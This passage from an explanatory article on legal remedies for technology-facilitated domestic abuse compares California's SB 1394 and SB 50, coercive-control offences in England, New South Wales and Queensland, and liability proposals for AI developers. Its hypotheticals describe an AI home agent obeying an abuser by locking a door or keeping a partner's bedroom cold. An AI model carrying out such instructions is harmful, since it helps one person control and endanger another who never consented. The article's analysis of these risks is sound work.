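The amended law covers only vehicles with a maximum loaded weight rating below 6,001 pounds (about 2,700 kg). This excludes many large SUVs and pickups. The Tesla Model X, the car in the San Francisco case, has a higher rating.

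### A similar law for homes

The California Legislature extended the idea to homes with *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law lets a survivor ask the company that manages a device's accounts to remove a perpetrator's access. The two Californian laws require quite different proof.

| | Cars (SB 1394, as amended) | Home devices (SB 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of abuse | None | A court order, a police report or similar record, or a signed affidavit from someone such as a doctor, social worker or victim-services worker |
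| Proof of possession | Title, or a court order awarding the car | A document showing exclusive possession or control of the device |
| Deadline | Two business days | Two business days |
| What the company must do | End the other person's access | End the access, or explain how to reset the device |

A survivor doesn't need a conviction to use SB 50. The company can't charge her, ask the abuser's permission or tell him, though he will probably notice when his app stops working. If the company offers a reset instead, she must be able to do it at the device without a PIN or password. A reset like this would have helped the woman who couldn't turn off the living-room camera only if she had met the test of exclusive possession, which she probably couldn't have done.

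That requirement is the law's biggest limitation. Someone who still lives with an abusive partner can rarely show that the thermostat is hers alone, unless a court has already ordered him out. But without the requirement, either partner could use the law to lock the other out of a shared home.

The law excludes devices more than ten years old or that the company no longer supports. It also exempts any company covered by the Safe Connections Act, so a phone company that sells home cameras may not have to comply. A company that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each device, and a successful claimant can recover legal fees. An abuser who keeps using access after the company has removed it faces the same penalty.

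Neither law mentions AI agents. SB 50 defines an account to include any "other means" of accessing a device, which could reasonably cover an agent's token. It doesn't require companies to look for automations the abuser left behind. It may also be useless for software such as Home Assistant running on a computer at home, because the abuser may be the one who controls the accounts.

SB 719 may have made it harder to remove an agent's access to a car. The law used to cover any means of remotely getting data from a car or sending it commands. It now covers only a mobile app provided by the carmaker or on its behalf. An agent that uses the carmaker's programming interface might fall outside that definition, though a carmaker that closes the abuser's whole account would probably stop the agent too.

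Other proposals have moved slowly. Two Wisconsin bills on car access failed in 2024. The federal Safe Vehicle Access for Survivors Act, which also sets a two-business-day deadline, was still in committee, according to The Lobby News' *Safe Vehicle Access for Survivors Act*. A broader car bill with privacy protections for survivors passed a House committee in May 2026, but an industry group was still asking Congress to amend it that September, according to CollisionWeek's *Auto Glass Safety Council Urges Congress to Strengthen Right-to-Repair Protections* (2026). Both federal bills are about cars, so neither would extend SB 50's protections for California homes to other states.

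### Criminal offences and protective orders

Removing a person's access stops them from sending more commands, but it doesn't punish them for earlier ones. England and Wales have had an offence of controlling or coercive behaviour since 2015, and the Australian states of New South Wales and Queensland introduced similar offences in 2024 and 2025.

| | England and Wales | New South Wales | Queensland |
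|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships covered | Current or former partners, and relatives | Current or former intimate partners | Partners, relatives and informal carers |
| State of mind | Knew, or ought to have known, that the behaviour would have a serious effect | Intended to coerce or control | Intended to coerce or control |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 7 years | 14 years |

None of these offences depends on a particular device, so a prosecutor could include a cold bedroom, a locked door and a tracked car in one case. Since April 2023 the English offence has also covered a former partner who lives elsewhere. It doesn't cover a landlord or a nanny's employer, though harassment law might.

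The state of mind the law requires matters when someone uses an agent. A man who writes "make sure she stays in tonight" could claim that he never meant the agent to lock the door. In New South Wales, prosecutors would have to prove that he intended to control her, and his instruction would be good evidence. In England, it may be enough that he ought to have known his behaviour would seriously affect her. He may have a defence there if he believed he was acting in her best interests and his behaviour was reasonable, but not if he made her fear violence.

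All three offences require repeated or continuing behaviour. No court appears to have decided whether Tom has acted once or 30 times if he gives one instruction and the resulting automation makes the bedroom cold on 30 nights. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if his partner complained and he left the automation running, because he then made a further choice.

The United States has no federal offence of coercive control. The federal stalking law can apply when someone uses an electronic service to harass or intimidate another person, but it requires at least two acts and serious consequences, such as substantial emotional distress. State stalking laws vary.

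A protective order may be easier to get. In California, a judge can prohibit someone from "disturbing the peace" of a partner, and SB 50 made clear that this includes using connected home devices. The definition covers conduct through a third party and "by any method", so a judge wouldn't have to decide whether an AI agent counts as a third party. It also includes coercive control by "purpose or effect", so saying that the agent chose the method is a weaker excuse.

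Breaking such an order is a crime. If the order also gives the survivor exclusive use of the car and the home's devices, she can use it as proof under SB 1394 and SB 50, so it is worth asking the judge to name the car and devices in the order.

### Why product-security rules mostly miss this

Other laws require connected products to be secure, but mainly to keep strangers out. The UK's rules, in force since April 2024, ban universal default passwords and require makers to provide a way to report security flaws and to state how long they will supply updates. A thermostat could meet all three requirements and still let an abusive husband use it against his wife.

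The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is broader. Makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, and most other duties apply from December 2027. Products will have to protect against unauthorised access, let users permanently delete their data and settings, and record relevant activity, including changes to data and functions. That record could help a survivor, but users can opt out of it, and in practice the administrator may be the one who decides.

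An older Californian law likewise requires security features that protect a device from "unauthorized access", but the device treats a husband with the administrator account as authorised. The EU act does require makers to consider reasonably foreseeable use when they assess risks. A regulator could argue that abuse by a partner is foreseeable by now, though this would stretch a law that is mainly about cybersecurity.

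### Who answers for what an agent did

If Tom tells an agent to make the bedroom cold, he is the most obvious person to hold responsible, because he chose the target and gave the order, and the agent can't go to prison or pay damages. Criminal law has long dealt with people who use a tool or another person to cause harm.

The platform's responsibility is less clear. Tesla avoided liability in the San Francisco case partly because the judge doubted that the company could tell whether the allegations were true. A platform that ignores a valid SB 50 request has a much weaker excuse, because the law specifies what proof it must accept.

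A person suing the AI model's developer would usually have to show that the product was defective or the company was careless. Several American proposals would make this easier. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over a defective design if they could show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A claimant might argue that the agent could have refused to lock a thermostat someone else was using.

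The bill would also make "deployers" liable if they intentionally misused a system contrary to its intended use. In the text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, a deployer can be someone who uses an AI system for personal purposes, which would include Tom. But he could argue, as in the Intended Use cases, that a home agent is intended to change the heating.

A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would treat the developers of the most advanced AI models as manufacturers. A court deciding whether a model was defective could consider how well its control mechanisms worked and how the developer tested it. The bill also allows joint and several liability, which would let a victim recover full damages from any one of the companies responsible.

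In November 2026 three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties for companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) adds that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Tom's partner is a third party because she never gave the agent an instruction, but whether the clause would help her depends on what "unintended" means.

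| What the requester asks | What the agent does | Would the clause cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Warm up the kitchen" | Overheats the living room, where his partner is sitting | Probably, because nobody wanted this |
| "Make sure she stays in tonight" | Locks the front door | Unclear, because he wanted the result but didn't choose the method |
| "Set her bedroom to 14°C every night" | Creates the rule | Probably not, because the agent did what he asked |

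The clause best fits an honest mistake and least fits a clear abusive order. A court could reach a different result if it read "unintended" as unintended by the developer, since Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit harassment. But developers would resist that reading, because it would make a company liable whenever a customer got around one of its bans.

The outline's wording may change before it becomes a bill, and Transformer reports that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its focus on frontier models could also exclude a small model running on a home computer, even though such a model may be able to turn down a thermostat.
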